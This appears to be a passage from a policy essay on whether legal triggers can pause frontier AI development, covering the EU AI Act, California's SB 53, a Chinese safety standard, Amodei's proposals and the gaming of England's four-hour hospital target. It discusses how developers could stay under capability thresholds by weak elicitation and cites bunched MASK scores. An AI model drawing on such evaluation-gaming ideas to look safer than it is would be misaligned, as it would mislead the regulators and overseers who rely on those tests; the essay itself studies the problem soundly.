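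Reports that carry no penalty can also become uninformative. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy a California law and kept its own policy alongside it. A company may have good reasons to separate its legal duties from its ambitions, but readers then need to know which document governs its decisions.

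### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it must set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using their own tiers, defined at least partly by capability. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their tests failed to elicit the model's full capabilities.

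If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, or expects to soon, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again before going ahead. This applies to development as well as release, and it comes close to an automatic pause because the developer has promised not to proceed until it finds the risk acceptable. But the developer writes the criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge that decision, and since August 2026 has had the power to fine a company or order it to restrict or recall a model.

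The Act does contain one numerical trigger, a presumption that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. This number is hard to distort through weak elicitation because it doesn't come from testing the model. But it measures the size of the training run, and crossing it creates duties to test and report without requiring a pause.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company whose framework includes a pause may therefore be legally required to carry it out. This makes it riskier to break a commitment, and also riskier to make a precise one. The company can still amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

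China comes closest to making release depend on a test score. Public chatbots there must undergo a security assessment, and a 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets the pass rates. A model must answer at least 90% of a sample of questions acceptably and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The test mostly covers forbidden content, such as political material and discrimination. The standard is not a law, and a low score blocks public release but does not halt development.

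None of the EU, the United States and China appears to have a law in force that automatically pauses development when a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous-capability test. Amodei's November proposals would move American law in that direction. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a model that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety could not go on to training or deployment. Regulators could also block a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. A company that could not set its own thresholds would lose one of its easiest ways to avoid crossing them, but someone would still have to make the difficult judgement of whether safety improvements were "matching", with a great deal of money depending on it.

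Some critics would rather not let developers pass a threshold by adding safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would end the argument over whether safeguards were good enough, but evaluators would still have to decide which models were that powerful. Their decision would have more serious consequences than under any pause, because the developer could never resume.

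### The four-hour target in England's hospitals

A trigger can distort behaviour badly and still be worth having. England's health service told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and put managers under strong pressure to comply. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that large numbers of patients left the emergency department just before the four hours were up, the same kind of bunching that researchers found in Gujarat and New York.

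Gruber and colleagues estimated how long patients would have waited without the target by fitting a smooth curve, much as the New York study did. The target shortened the waits of affected patients by about 20 minutes. It also led doctors to give more intensive treatment in the emergency department and to admit more patients to the wards, some of them probably just to meet the target. Yet mortality among affected patients fell by about 14%.

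The extra admissions were a distortion, but they might have saved those lives. The researchers compared patients with more and less severe conditions, and hospitals at busier and quieter times, and concluded that the shorter waits were the more likely cause. They call this evidence suggestive.

England's target did good because the easiest way to meet it was usually to treat patients sooner. By contrast, when a teacher in New York added a mark, the pupil knew no more history, and when an auditor in Gujarat wrote down 140 milligrams, the chimney was no cleaner. Frankel and Kartik's model assumes that all gaming is wasteful in this way, so following it would have meant setting a less strict target than England's.

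An AI trigger could work like the hospital target if developers had to build real safeguards to meet it. Anthropic, for example, built its classifiers against weapons requests partly to meet a standard, and they made misuse harder. A threshold that a developer can stay below by testing less has no such benefit. Bunching alone, such as xAI's MASK scores just under 50%, does not show which case applies.
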